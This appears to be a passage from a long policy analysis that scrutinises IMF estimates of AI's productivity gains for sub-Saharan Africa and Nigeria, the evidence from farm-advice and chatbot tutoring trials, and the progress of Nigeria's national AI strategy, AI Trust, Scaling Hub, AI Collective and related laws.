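*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), also by IMF economists, uses a model of the world economy in which sectors and countries affect one another. It finds that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and that better preparedness would probably not close the gap entirely. Schindler and colleagues estimate that gains are about five times as large in Europe as in sub-Saharan Africa. The two studies compare different groups of countries, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but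 in both models poorer countries gain less.

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper released eleven days before the paper on Africa, draws on records of how people used the AI company Anthropic's models between January 2025 and February 2026. It values the working time that AI already saves at 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP.

That is more than three times the gain that Schindler and colleagues expect in Europe over a decade. But Fan and Nguyen measure the wage cost of the time saved, which is not the same as extra output. If a consultant finishes a report two hours early and goes home, AI has saved two hours of paid time but GDP hasn't changed. Fan and Nguyen call their figure indicative.

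Fan and Nguyen find that in developing economies, nearly all the value from AI use comes from a small group of professionals. This fits the Africa paper, where a few office sectors produce most of the gain. They also find that AI use spreads more slowly beyond that group in countries where English isn't an official language. English is Nigeria's official language, which should help AI use spread there.

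### A diagnosis or a forecast?

Schindler and colleagues answer most of these objections by calling the estimate a "current-conditions diagnostic rather than a forecast", and they write that it builds in today's barriers to adoption. On that view, pointing out that AI will improve or that more Nigerians will use it is not a criticism of the estimate. The estimate shows how much the barriers reduce Nigeria's gains, and the economists calculate separately what might happen if governments removed those barriers.

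This is a fair defence of the comparison between countries. If the economists treat every country the same way, errors in the saving or from outdated exposure scores affect all of them, and their ranking may still be right. The defence doesn't cover errors specific to Nigeria, such as those from poor job data.

It is a weaker defence of the number itself, because nothing in the formula depends on time. Acemoglu's version covers ten years because he estimates which tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand to AI within a decade. Schindler and colleagues instead use the share of people who already use AI. If that share never changed, much of the gain should arrive well before the ten years end, and some of it may have arrived already. A diagnosis of present conditions doesn't need a ten-year period, and giving it one makes it look like a forecast. The economists add to that impression by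 writing that productivity is "projected to rise by only 0.2 percent cumulatively over the next decade".

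## What would make the gain ten times larger, and does the evidence support it?

In the high-adoption scenario, AI raises the region's productivity by 2.1 per cent over ten years, instead of 0.2 per cent, and its GDP by about 4 per cent. The IMF economists warn against reading this scenario as an "automatic upside case", because it depends on governments removing the barriers to adoption. They don't estimate how likely that is.

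### Adding up the scenario

Schindler and colleagues start from the current-conditions estimate and add one change at a time:

| Step | What changes | Added over ten years | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Broader exposure | AI becomes useful in more sectors outside farming | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Faster adoption | Many more workers and firms use AI | 0.8 | 1.3 |
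| Farm productivity | AI helps farmers grow more | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Extra investment | Firms invest more because they are more productive | 1.9 | 4.0 |

The first four rows cover productivity, and the last converts the productivity gain into a GDP gain. Nearly half of the 4 per cent therefore comes from investment that the economists assume will follow, as in the smaller estimate.

The split between the rows is partly a presentation choice. The formula multiplies exposure by adoption, so doubling both quadruples the gain. A chart that shows them as separate steps has to include the extra gain from raising both in one step or the other.

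The adoption step assumes that about 40 per cent of workers or firms use AI, compared with 9 per cent now. Since the gain is proportional to adoption, it should rise from 0.2 to about 0.9. The increase of 0.7 is close enough to the published 0.8, given the rounding.

The same check fails for Europe and the Western Hemisphere. The economists write that adoption there would nearly double to 40 per cent. That should nearly double the gain of 1 per cent, but they add only 0.2 of a percentage point and don't explain why. This affects one of their more hopeful conclusions, that Africa's gains could approach those of richer regions. On their figures, faster adoption alone would bring Africa's gain to 1.0 per cent and Europe's to 1.2. If gains were proportional to adoption in both places, Africa would still gain only about half as much as Europe.

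### Nigeria in the scenario

Schindler and colleagues label Nigeria on their chart of national gains but don't print a value for it. The regional figure of 2.1 per cent is only a rough guide to Nigeria's gain.

The farm step probably helps Nigeria more than South Africa. Agriculture makes up less than 5 per cent of South Africa's economy, so even a large improvement in farming would add little to the national total. Agriculture is a much bigger part of Nigeria's economy. Nigeria also starts with more office work than most of the region, so faster AI adoption would affect more of its work. Both points suggest a substantial gain for Nigeria if the assumptions hold, but they don't establish how large it would be.

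### Ten times, not twenty

The day after the paper came out, Whitehead (2026), in *IMF: Faster AI Adoption Could Lift Africa's GDP by 4%*, described the larger gain as "twenty times the current trajectory". That divides 4 per cent by 0.2 per cent, but the first figure is for GDP and the second is for productivity.

Like for like, the ratio is about ten:

- productivity: 2.1 ÷ 0.2 = 10.5
- GDP: 4.0 ÷ 0.4 = 10

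The tenfold figure is approximate because a published 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding. The productivity gain could therefore be between 8 and 14 times as large.

The mistake is easy to make. Nairametrics' *IMF: AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by 4%* (2026) also compares the two figures, and even the IMF economists' article for Inter Press Service mixes them up.

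### Will AI spread like phones or like electricity?

To judge how fast AI might spread, Schindler and colleagues plot the share of people in sub-Saharan Africa who used electricity, mobile phones and the internet against the number of years since each became easy to use. Phones and the internet spread quickly, while electricity spread slowly. On the same chart, they mark 16 per cent as low AI adoption and 30 per cent as high.

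The comparison gives some support for rapid adoption. Africans took up mobile phones without waiting for landlines, and someone who already has a smartphone can start using a chatbot the same day, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires to every building. AI companies also charge by use, so a small firm in Kano doesn't have to buy its own servers.

But AI needs the older technologies to work. A phone company could cover a whole town by putting up a mast with a diesel generator, whereas a firm that wants to use AI throughout the day needs its own devices, power and data. In 2024 only 38 per cent of Africans used the internet, less than the share of workers or firms that use AI in the scenario.

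The 40 per cent is also above the 30 per cent marked "high" on the economists' own chart. Under the formula, the gain would be about 0.5 of a percentage point instead of 0.8 if adoption reached 30 per cent. At 16 per cent, it would be less than 0.2.

The formula also gives new users the same saving as existing users in their sector, but the existing users, who Fan and Nguyen found are mostly a small group of professionals, may have the most to gain. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, another IMF working paper, advise governments in countries with weaker skills to lower the cost of learning and introducing AI rather than concentrate only on access. If new users need more training and save less time, four times as many users will produce less than four times the gain.

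### What the farm step requires

The farm step departs further from the original method. Farm work counts as low exposure because AI can't do physical tasks such as weeding. Schindler and colleagues argue that AI can still help farmers decide what to plant, when to spray and how much fertiliser to use. They point out that African crop yields are typically only 25 to 33 per cent of what the land could produce.

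The assumed gain in farm productivity isn't published, but we can work backwards to estimate it. Suppose farm output is worth a fifth of GDP. Farm productivity would then have to rise by 4 per cent to add 0.8 per cent to the whole economy's productivity, since 0.20 × 4 = 0.8.

How ambitious a 4 per cent gain is depends on how well the advice works and how many farmers follow it. To reach it, farmers who produce a quarter of the output would need to use the advice if it raises their productivity by 16 per cent, but every farmer would if it raises productivity by only 4 per cent. Pooled results from earlier mobile advice services in sub-Saharan Africa and India show an average yield gain of about 4 per cent, so the case in which every farmer has to use the advice is realistic.

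Yield also differs from productivity. If a farmer buys extra fertiliser, hires two more workers and harvests 15 per cent more, yield has risen, but part of the increase comes from the added inputs.

### Farm advice: what tested AI and what didn't

The most striking result in studies of AI advice comes from Touza and others (2025), who examined a text-message service called NDEMRI. According to Schindler and colleagues, farmers who used it had 16.6 per cent higher yields and 23 per cent higher farm incomes over one season than a matched control group.

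Matching compares each user with a similar farmer who didn't use the service. It can account for traits researchers record, such as farm size or education, but not for ambition or a good relationship with the local seed dealer, so the farmers who sign up may be the ones who would have done better anyway. Touza and others also found larger gains among heavier users, which could mean that the advice works, or that keener farmers both read more messages and tend their crops better. The result also comes from only one season, and a gain in a year of good rain may not hold in a dry one.

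Stories from providers are even weaker evidence, because one farmer's experience can't establish an average gain. For example, Wanjeri Mbugua of TomorrowNow, which sends farmers weather alerts, told DevelopmentAid that a farmer named Euphrasia Masai saved her nearly mature maize by digging drainage after receiving a text warning of heavy rain.

The Nigerian evidence is about simpler technology. *Adoption impact and heterogeneity of mobile agricultural advisory technologies among smallholder farmers* (2025) covers 795 rice farmers in Ebonyi State, in the south-east, some of whom used an app called RiceAdvice. Users harvested 1,907 kilograms more per hectare than comparable non-users, which is a very large effect for advice alone. The researchers used matching here too, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of farmer who installs an app.

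Schindler and colleagues also cite randomised trials of digital advice for farmers in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda, taken from a Brookings Institution article. In such trials, researchers choose by lottery who gets the advice, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The economists write that the advice raised yields by "up to" 15 per cent, which is the best result and not the average, or by 20 to 30 per cent when farmers also got other inputs. They don't give a separate result for Nigeria or specify which services used AI.

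Trials of ordinary text messages in Kenya show why the average matters. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2019) reports that messages to sugar cane growers raised yields by 11.5 per cent. When researchers tried the same messages again, they found no significant effect. Anyone who had seen only the first trial could reasonably have expected a double-digit gain.

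In a more recent Kenyan evaluation, Root Capital (2026), a non-profit lender to farm businesses, found that more macadamia growers would recommend its text and voice advice than would not. But comparing randomly chosen users with a control group gave less favourable results on what they had learned. Root Capital cautions against treating farmers' opinions of a service as proof of its effects.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which describes a project funded by the Gates Foundation, calls the effect of text messages modest but cheap to achieve. AI could well do better, because a chatbot can answer a question about the yellow spots on one farmer's cassava, in the farmer's own language, while a text service sends everyone the same reminder. That is a good reason to test AI advice, but results from text messages can't show how well it works.

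Nigeria may have more to gain than most. Imohimi reports in *FG, IFAD, adopt AI for agricultural extension* that a government project coordinator told a workshop the country has one farm adviser for every 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, against a benchmark of one for every 800 to 1,000. In the first Kenyan sugar cane trial, the gains were concentrated among growers with no training and little contact with the sugar company's staff. Many Nigerian farmers are in a similar position. The federal government and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, are exploring AI advice for them.

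But advice only helps if a farmer can act on it. Accurate advice about fertiliser is of little use to someone who can't afford to buy any. J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, notes that formal advice programmes are less likely to target women farmers, and that these women often have less say over what their household grows.

One of the biggest numbers in the IMF paper's farming passage is a projection, cited by Schindler and colleagues, that maize production in sub-Saharan Africa could rise from about 80 million to nearly 170 million tonnes by 2050. The projection assumes better seed varieties, plant nutrition, and pest and weed control. AI might help farmers adopt these methods, but the projected doubling comes from the methods themselves.

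### The tutoring trial in Benin City

The best Nigerian evidence on AI is about teaching. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, ran a randomised trial for the World Bank in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The subject was English. (The IMF economists' article for Inter Press Service opens with a Nigerian teacher using a chatbot for maths, which isn't what this trial tested.)

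First-year senior secondary students, usually about 15 years old, could volunteer for an after-school programme, and 52 per cent did. A lottery assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group. The programme consisted of twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students sat in pairs at a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and walked around to keep them on task. The researchers had written the prompts so that the chatbot would act as a tutor rather than just give answers.

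At the end, both groups took a written test, mostly on English, with some questions on AI and digital skills. De Simone and colleagues measure the gains in standard deviations, a unit for how spread out the scores are:

| Test | Gain from winning a place |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| English questions | 0.24 |
| AI questions | 0.31 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 |
| School's own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 |

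A gain of 0.24 would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 59 per cent of it. That is a good result for a school programme. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of trials in poorer countries in which the median gain in reading was 0.14. The exam result is especially encouraging because the schools set the exam themselves and it covered the whole year's work.

The trial has several weaknesses:

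- **Missing students.** Only 422 students in the chatbot group and 337 in the control group took the final test, or 64 and 50 per cent. If weaker students dropped out of one group more than the other, the comparison is skewed. The researchers tested for this with pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and the effect remained positive.
- **One large school.** A third of the students with a place were at Idia College. Without that school, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only weakly significant.
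- **Extra time.** The control group had no additional lessons. The chatbot group was offered 18 more hours of supervised English, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the hours. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the result, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but they recommend a future trial that includes teachers without the chatbot.

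Other problems probably made the measured effect smaller. Power cuts and internet failures were common, many students struggled to create accounts at first, and some control students attended the sessions. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a newer one might teach better.

In a review for the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code for *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every table and chart. That rules out arithmetic errors but has no bearing on how to interpret the result.

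### Two years of schooling in six weeks?

Schindler and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to "roughly two years of schooling", and the World Bank's blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots* uses nearly the same wording. Hills and Henkel devoted the episode *Is two years of learning possible in six weeks with AI?* of their education podcast to the claim.

The conversion to years of learning divides the gain in the trial by what a student normally learns in a year. De Simone and colleagues equate 0.24 standard deviations with 1.5 years and 0.31 with two years. Both imply that a typical Nigerian student gains only about 0.16 standard deviations a year. Because that yearly gain is so small, any decent programme looks large when its effect is expressed in years, and the result partly reflects how little students learn at school.

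The two-year figure also uses the whole test, including the questions about AI. Students who had spent six weeks with a chatbot naturally knew more about chatbots than those who hadn't. For English, the trial's main subject, the researchers' own figure is 1.5 years.

De Simone and colleagues project that a student who attended for a full school year would gain about 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that each session helps as much as the last. By the same conversion, that is 14 years of schooling in one year. That figure isn't credible, and the researchers don't claim it. They advise using such measures to rank programmes rather than as exact quantities. It is fairer to describe the result as a useful improvement in English after 18 extra hours than as two years of schooling.

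Even a perfect trial of tutoring would do little to support the 2.1 per cent, because better schooling isn't one of the four productivity steps. Schindler and colleagues treat it as a possible extra. The benefit would also be slow to reach the economy, because a 15-year-old who improves now may not start work for several years, and will be one new worker among many who had no such lessons. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the improvement in English could raise a participant's wages by 14 per cent, but they used Kenyan data on how learning affects pay because they had none for Nigeria. They also didn't follow the students to see whether the improvement lasted.

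The programme was cheap, at about 48 dollars a student, or 9 dollars for each additional student, so a larger trial is worthwhile even if the true effect is half as big as estimated.

### Health

The strongest health figures that Schindler and colleagues cite come from Kenya, where a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. For Nigeria, they mention WhatsApp chatbots for maternal and child health but give no results.

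The Kenyan result is promising for Nigerian clinics that have similar staff and equipment. As with schooling, the estimate would leave out much of the benefit, because treating the same number of patients with fewer mistakes makes people better off but may hardly change GDP.

### From a trial to a whole economy

Even a real effect found in a well-run trial can shrink when a government tries to reach millions of people. The Benin City researchers chose schools with computer labs, worked with students who wanted to take part, and sent monitors to the sessions. A national programme would have to include schools without computers and students who would rather not attend. De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that effects usually get smaller as programmes grow.

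Widespread use also changes prices. If one farmer in a district grows 15 per cent more tomatoes, she sells them at the usual price and earns 15 per cent more. If every farmer does so, the price falls. Shoppers benefit, but the farmers' incomes rise by much less than the trial suggested, and may fall. The 23 per cent rise in incomes that Touza and others found among users of one service might not hold if everyone used it.

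Other effects work in the opposite direction. Cheaper maize lowers costs for poultry farmers and flour mills, which can then produce more. The basic formula already includes a simple version of this, because it weights each sector by everything it produces. Schindler and colleagues add that the effect can be larger when many other businesses depend on the sector that improves.

They give most attention to what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In an invented example, an economy spends half its income on accounting and half on nursing. AI doubles the number of accounts each accountant can prepare, and the price halves. Nobody wants twice as many accounts, so people spend less on accounting and more on nursing, where AI has changed little. Accounting now makes up a smaller share of the economy, so further improvements in it add less to total output. This drag on growth gets stronger as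 progress becomes more uneven across sectors.

Youssouf Kiendrebeogo, one of the IMF paper's eight team members, estimated this effect for selected countries in the region. In a study that the paper lists as forthcoming, he finds that it cuts productivity gains by around 0.1 percentage point a year, with large differences between countries. Schindler and colleagues call the effect limited and write that it doesn't change their main conclusion.

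A drag of 0.1 percentage points a year would remove nearly half of the productivity gain, which is 2.1 per cent over ten years, or about 0.21 per cent a year. That would leave a gain of about 1.1 per cent over the decade, and the GDP gain would fall from 4 per cent to roughly 2 per cent if investment fell in proportion. The drag seems small only when compared with the "nearly half a percentage point" of extra GDP growth a year, and that comparison again sets a productivity figure against a GDP figure.

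This subtraction may take off too much. Kiendrebeogo used a different model, developed at the OECD. His slow case follows the spread of electricity, and his fast case follows the average of mobile phones and the internet. His gains before the drag may therefore be larger than 0.21 per cent a year. The OECD's estimates range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and a drag of 0.1 would remove between a sixth and two-fifths of that. The IMF paper doesn't give his gains before the drag, so it isn't possible to work out the right proportion for the region or for Nigeria.

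The drag also shouldn't be subtracted from the current-conditions gain of about 0.02 per cent a year, although it is five times as large. It arises because some sectors advance faster than others, so it would be very small if AI barely changed any of them.

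## What are the National AI Strategy, AI Trust, Scaling Hub and AI Collective, and what have they delivered?

The larger gain in the IMF paper depends on governments removing the barriers to AI. Four of the six initiatives that the communications ministry linked to the paper are plans or organisations for doing that, and the other two are language projects. By late 2026 the four had reached very different stages:

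| Initiative | Launch or announcement | Money made public | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy | April 2025 | No budget of its own | A final text, from September 2025 |
| National AI Trust | February 2025 | None | Cabinet approval and a design process |
| AI Scaling Hub | June 2026 | 7.5 million dollars | A fund, an organisation to run it and a challenge for public institutions |
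| AI Collective | April 2025 | 1.5 million dollars from its main funder | A working network that trains people and holds events |

The published sums come to 9 million dollars. In a country of well over 200 million people, that is about four cents each.

### The strategy

In 2023 the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy announced that it would ask leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent to help write a national strategy. About 120 experts, some of them living abroad, met from 15 to 18 April 2024 to write a first version, according to the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR, 2026), a government research centre founded in 2020. The ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), a full draft, followed that August. Tijani launched the strategy in Lagos on 15 April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI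 Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*), but the final text was not released until September.

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists 151 contributors, one of them twice. Many work at universities, and others work at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Some of the companies that hope to sell AI in Nigeria therefore helped shape the strategy, which is common in consultations of this kind.

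The strategy covers 2025 to 2029 and has three broad objectives: economic growth, social development and technological leadership. Under these objectives, it sets out five pillars (infrastructure, a network of companies and researchers, adoption, responsible use and governance), 12 goals and 34 initiatives. The entry in the OECD's policy database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), lists two numerical targets: giving at least 70 per cent of workers aged 16 to 35 AI-related skills and cutting unemployment by five percentage points.

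The strategy's target of cutting unemployment by five percentage points is impossible on current figures. Nigeria's statistics bureau put unemployment at 4.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, so the cut would take it below zero. In 2023 the bureau began counting anyone who works at least an hour a week as employed. The strategy's source on unemployment is a KPMG outlook for the first half of 2023, from before the change, when published rates were far higher, and nobody seems to have updated the target.

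Many of the 34 initiatives involve creating something new, such as national computing centres, a research fund, AI plans for individual industries, an ethics group and an independent regulator. The ethics group was still only an aim in the summer of 2026, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey by the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert and the non-profit AI Safety Nigeria. The regulator exists only in proposed laws.

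Funding is the biggest gap. In the August 2024 draft, the implementation plan is one page with four headings (governance, milestones, monitoring and funding) and nothing under them. The draft rates a funding shortfall as moderately likely and highly damaging, and proposes seeking more public and private money.

The final version doesn't seem to have solved this. Nairametrics' *Funding gap threatens Nigeria’s AI growth despite strong implementation* (2025) covers a review, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, published two months after the final text. The reviewers praise Nigeria for putting projects into practice but call funding "the weakest area", because the strategy has no explicit budget lines and relies on outside partners. Some other African governments have published figures. Techeconomy, a Nigerian business site, lists a 46-million-dollar costed plan in Senegal and a budget of about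 335,000 dollars in Zambia, which is tiny but lets Zambians check whether the government has spent it.

The government spends some money on AI even though the strategy has no budget. NCAIR lists 12 billion naira (roughly $8 million at early-2026 exchange rates) for six digital-economy research clusters and more than 30 billion naira (roughly $21 million) of public investment in university centres that turn research into products. Only part of this money will go to AI, and neither programme is one of the four initiatives.

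### Has the government adopted it?

The ministry has launched and published the strategy, but Buza and Taha call it non-binding, so a hospital, state government or company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

It is unclear whether the strategy still needs approval from the National Assembly, Nigeria's parliament. On 26 March, eleven months after the launch, Emenike (2026), in *Tijani*, reported that the strategy was "now ready for rollout" and that the Assembly would give final approval within weeks. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July, don't record any such vote. A ministry can publish a strategy without parliament, so a vote may never have been necessary. But the Assembly passes the federal budget, so its support would matter if the strategy is to get its own funding.

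### The two-year impact report

In April 2026 NCAIR published *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, an 85-page compilation of AI activity in the country. The two years in the title began with the 2024 workshop, and the final strategy had been public for only seven months when the compilation came out.

The report's headline claims are that AI skills programmes have reached more than 700,000 people, that AI has attracted over $1.85 billion in investment commitments and that Nigeria has more than 120 active AI start-ups. In the preface, Olubayo Adekanmbi, who heads the non-profit Data Science Nigeria, writes that including a project isn't meant to imply that the strategy caused it, and Tijani makes the same point in the foreword. This is a fair caveat, and a rather unusual one for a government to print in a report on its own achievements, but the title and the dashboard of large numbers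 give the impression that the strategy was responsible.

The dashboard also uses stronger words than the chapters do. Its labels are "Total AI Investment" where the investment chapter refers to commitments, and "AI-Trained" where the skills chapter refers to people "reached". A company that announces a data centre has made a commitment, which becomes an investment only as the company spends the money.

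The totals are hard to reproduce. Of the 1.85 billion dollars, over 1.6 billion is for data centres and most of the rest is venture capital. But NCAIR gives a price for only three data centre projects, all private, by Kasi Cloud, MTN and Equinix. These add up to 507 million dollars, less than a third of the data centre figure.

The compilation's training total of about 536,000 people has a similar gap. It includes smaller programmes, but the largest are Microsoft's, with 350,000 people, and the government's Three Million Technical Talent programme, with 135,000. The government programme also teaches subjects such as cybersecurity, and it began in November 2023, before the workshop. Microsoft has issued about 43,000 certificates, or one for every eight people it trained.

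Some of the entries have little to do with policy, including a feature film about AI and an award to a single engineer. The two people who led the work also have a stake in how it looks. Its technical editor, Olubunmi Ajala, directs NCAIR and advises the minister, and Adekanmbi's organisation appears throughout as a provider of training and software. This doesn't make the entries false, and most of them include links. The compilation works well as a catalogue, but it can't replace an evaluation, which the OECD's entry lists as planned but not yet done.

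### The Trust

The ministry announced on 4 February 2025 that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved a National AI Trust. Ten AI experts would sit on it with the communications and science ministers. The trust would raise money, oversee AI development and steer investment towards important industries.

Officials have since described it in ways that are hard to reconcile:

- In August 2025 Tijani named the Trust among the bodies that Nigeria had already established, as Balogun (2025), in *Tijani*, reported.
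- In April 2026 NCAIR gave its entry on the Trust the heading "Nigeria Establishes National AI Trust".
- In June 2026 Tijani presented a vision for the Trust at a two-day meeting in London, where the participants discussed how to design it.
- In July 2026 Esene, writing for the ministry, explained what the Trust "is designed to provide" but gave no results.

The cabinet has approved the Trust, but there is no good evidence that it is operating. The London meeting is the best guide to its status. Warwick Business School, which hosted the meeting, describes it as one of three and the only one outside Nigeria. Microsoft, Goldman Sachs, Jaguar Land Rover and UNESCO sent people, and the school's academics spoke about how other institutions work and how the Trust could stay independent. A body that had been running for over a year would presumably have settled such questions. The Guardian Nigeria's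 *Bosun Tijani launches Nigeria’s AI trust vision in London* calls the Trust "the proposed trust", and Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* lists its status as "under deliberation".

The AI Trust's legal form is also unsettled. It might become a trust in the legal sense, where trustees look after money or property for the benefit of others, or it might be an advisory council, a company or a public agency with "trust" in its name. A legal trust would need assets to manage, and nobody has announced any. The functions in the published descriptions include guidance, oversight and coordination, but not licences, inspections or fines, so the Trust looks more like an adviser and fundraiser than a regulator.

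Warwick Business School says the Trust will be separate from the government, but the 2025 plan gave seats to two ministers, which would make that difficult. Independence also depends on who appoints the experts and who pays them. The school's partners for the London meeting were the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, and Co-creation Hub, a Nigerian innovation company that Tijani co-founded before he entered government. Tijani said in London that the Trust would outlast the present government if it could show its value. An act of parliament would protect it better, because a new cabinet can drop its predecessor's plan but can't abolish a statutory body by itself.

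Tijani's claim that the AI Trust is the first of its kind can't be tested until the Trust's powers, members and funding are settled. Many of its proposed functions already exist elsewhere. Buza and Taha describe an Egyptian council that sets national AI priorities under the communications minister, an Algerian council of scientific advisers, and a Vietnamese fund for AI development. A single body outside government that combined advice, oversight and investment might well be new.

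### The Scaling Hub

Small AI trials often end when the grant runs out, and the Scaling Hub is meant to help successful ones expand. The federal government and the Gates Foundation announced its $7.5 million fund, and Lagos Business School runs it. According to NCAIR, selected projects will get grants, technical help and mentoring. NCAIR doesn't say how much of the money comes from the foundation and how much from the government.

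The Hub formally opened in late June 2026 (Oluokun, 2026, *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation*), together with the Scaling AI for Development Challenge, which is intended to speed up the use of AI in public institutions. Tijani responded to the IMF paper a month later, too soon to reasonably expect results. It is unclear why the African policy review from November 2025, seven months before the opening, counted "scaling hubs" as evidence of Nigeria's strong implementation.

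No projects selected for the Scaling Hub have been identified. The Gates Foundation funds other AI work in Nigeria that could easily be mistaken for the Hub's. It has supported Ask Kaduna and KanGen, which answer questions about government services in Kaduna and Kano states, and a Lagos website that helps organisations check whether they use AI responsibly. Data Science Nigeria did the technical work on all three, and NCAIR lists them separately from the Hub.

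The Hub's most important choice will be what evidence it accepts as proof that a project works. Neither NCAIR nor Esene describes a standard. The chatbot tutoring trial in Benin City shows why one is needed, because its result was promising but the trial had serious weaknesses. A cautious fund would pay for a second trial with a better comparison before paying for a national programme, but pressure to show large numbers might lead it to skip that step.

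At the trial's cost of 48 dollars a student, the entire fund would pay for about 156,000 students to take the six-week course once. Nigeria has many millions of schoolchildren, and the money also has to cover health and farming. The Hub can realistically pay to prepare a tool for wide use, but federal and state governments would then have to pay to run it every year.

Two administrative obstacles could slow this down. Since February 2025, federal institutions have needed clearance from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the ministry's technology policy, before they buy an AI system worth 10 million naira or more. The threshold is only about 7,000 dollars, so most substantial projects will need clearance. The check could prevent bad purchases, but it also adds another wait for approval.

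The other obstacle is data. In June, Eleanya (2026) warned in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions* that Nigeria's plans could falter before they begin if government bodies keep working in isolation. The ministry had acknowledged much of this in its 2024 draft, which describes organisations keeping separate records in different formats. If a clinic and a state health ministry record the same patient differently, a tool that worked in the clinic may fail when it has to use both sets of records.

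### The Collective

The AI Collective, a network with no legal powers, has delivered the most. Tijani unveiled it in Lagos on the same day as the strategy.

Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, gave 1.5 million dollars to start the network. The Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative have also funded it, but NCAIR doesn't say how much they gave. The Policy Innovation Centre coordinates the network, and three partners do much of the work: Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID). The plan at the launch was for volunteers to lead groups in fields such as health, farming, telecommunications and finance, and for a platform, Diaspora Connect, to bring in Nigerians living abroad.

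NCAIR's list of what the network did in its first year includes:

- a launch meeting of more than 75 leaders from companies, start-ups and other institutions
- AI training for more than 120 journalists, lecturers and media professionals
- an online seminar on AI in health care with 220 participants
- a free online library of Nigerian AI tools, data and events
- a video course for business leaders, with over 20,000 views
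- a survey by Lagos Business School of what 500 people think about AI
- six issues of a "monthly" newsletter

These activities are real, and anyone can open the library or watch the videos, but that doesn't show what effect they have had. A count of 20,000 views doesn't show whether any company changed how it works, and NCAIR says several companies use the course for staff training but doesn't name them. A survey of 500 people can be useful if the sample is good, because officials otherwise have little idea what Nigerians outside the technology business want from AI.

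The partners were still active in mid-2026. Premium Times' *CJID awards AI advocacy grants to 7 CSOs* (2026), a July press release, announces grants for seven civil-society organisations to campaign on responsible AI. CJID belongs to the Collective but also runs its own projects, so the grants may not be the Collective's work.

The same few organisations are involved in several of the initiatives. Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria both advised on the strategy and help run the Collective. The school also manages the Scaling Hub's fund, and the head of Data Science Nigeria helped lead the impact report. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, and it keeps the projects connected, but it also leaves few well-informed Nigerian organisations that could judge the results independently.

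### The data protection law

The strategy is not legally binding, so Nigerians who want protection from a harmful AI system have to rely on general laws. The most important is the Nigeria Data Protection Act, in force since June 2023, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone. If a bank's software rejects a trader's loan application and no employee looks at it, she can ask for a person to step in, explain her side and contest the decision.

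More detailed rules took effect in September 2025. Organisations must now assess the risks before they use personal data to make automated decisions or profile people. Those that use AI must also build in safeguards, test the system where mistakes do little harm, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough.

The data law's duties are substantial on paper, but they cover only personal data. If a chatbot gives thousands of farmers the wrong advice about pesticide without using any information about them, the law does not protect them.

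How well Nigeria enforces the Act is harder to establish. Esene's account of the ministry's response doesn't mention the IMF paper's footnote about weak organisation and enforcement. The September 2025 rules, in force ten months before the IMF paper came out, address part of the complaint about organisation. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, has worked with nine young AI companies on assessing their risks and published a guide based on this work in November 2025.

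The commission also penalises companies. In July 2025 it announced a fine of 766 million naira against the pay-television company MultiChoice Nigeria for violating subscribers' privacy and illegally sending their data abroad. So there is some enforcement, but the case wasn't about AI, and one large fine is little evidence of how the commission treats ordinary complaints. To test the footnote fairly, we would need to know how many complaints the commission receives, how many it resolves and how long it takes.

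From March 2028 the Central Bank will require banks and other payment companies to use automated systems against money laundering. An independent reviewer will have to check any AI in those systems every year for accuracy, bias and declining performance.

### The AI bills

Nigeria has no law specifically about AI. Several bills are before the National Assembly, and Buza and Taha list these as the main ones:

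| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Regulatory Authority Bill (HB 1810) | House of Representatives, October 2024 | Create a central body to enforce AI standards |
| National AI Commission Bill (SB 731) | Senate, February 2025 | Create a separate AI regulator |
| Digital Health Services Bill (HB 2198) | March 2025 | Set rules for AI in health care, including diagnosis |
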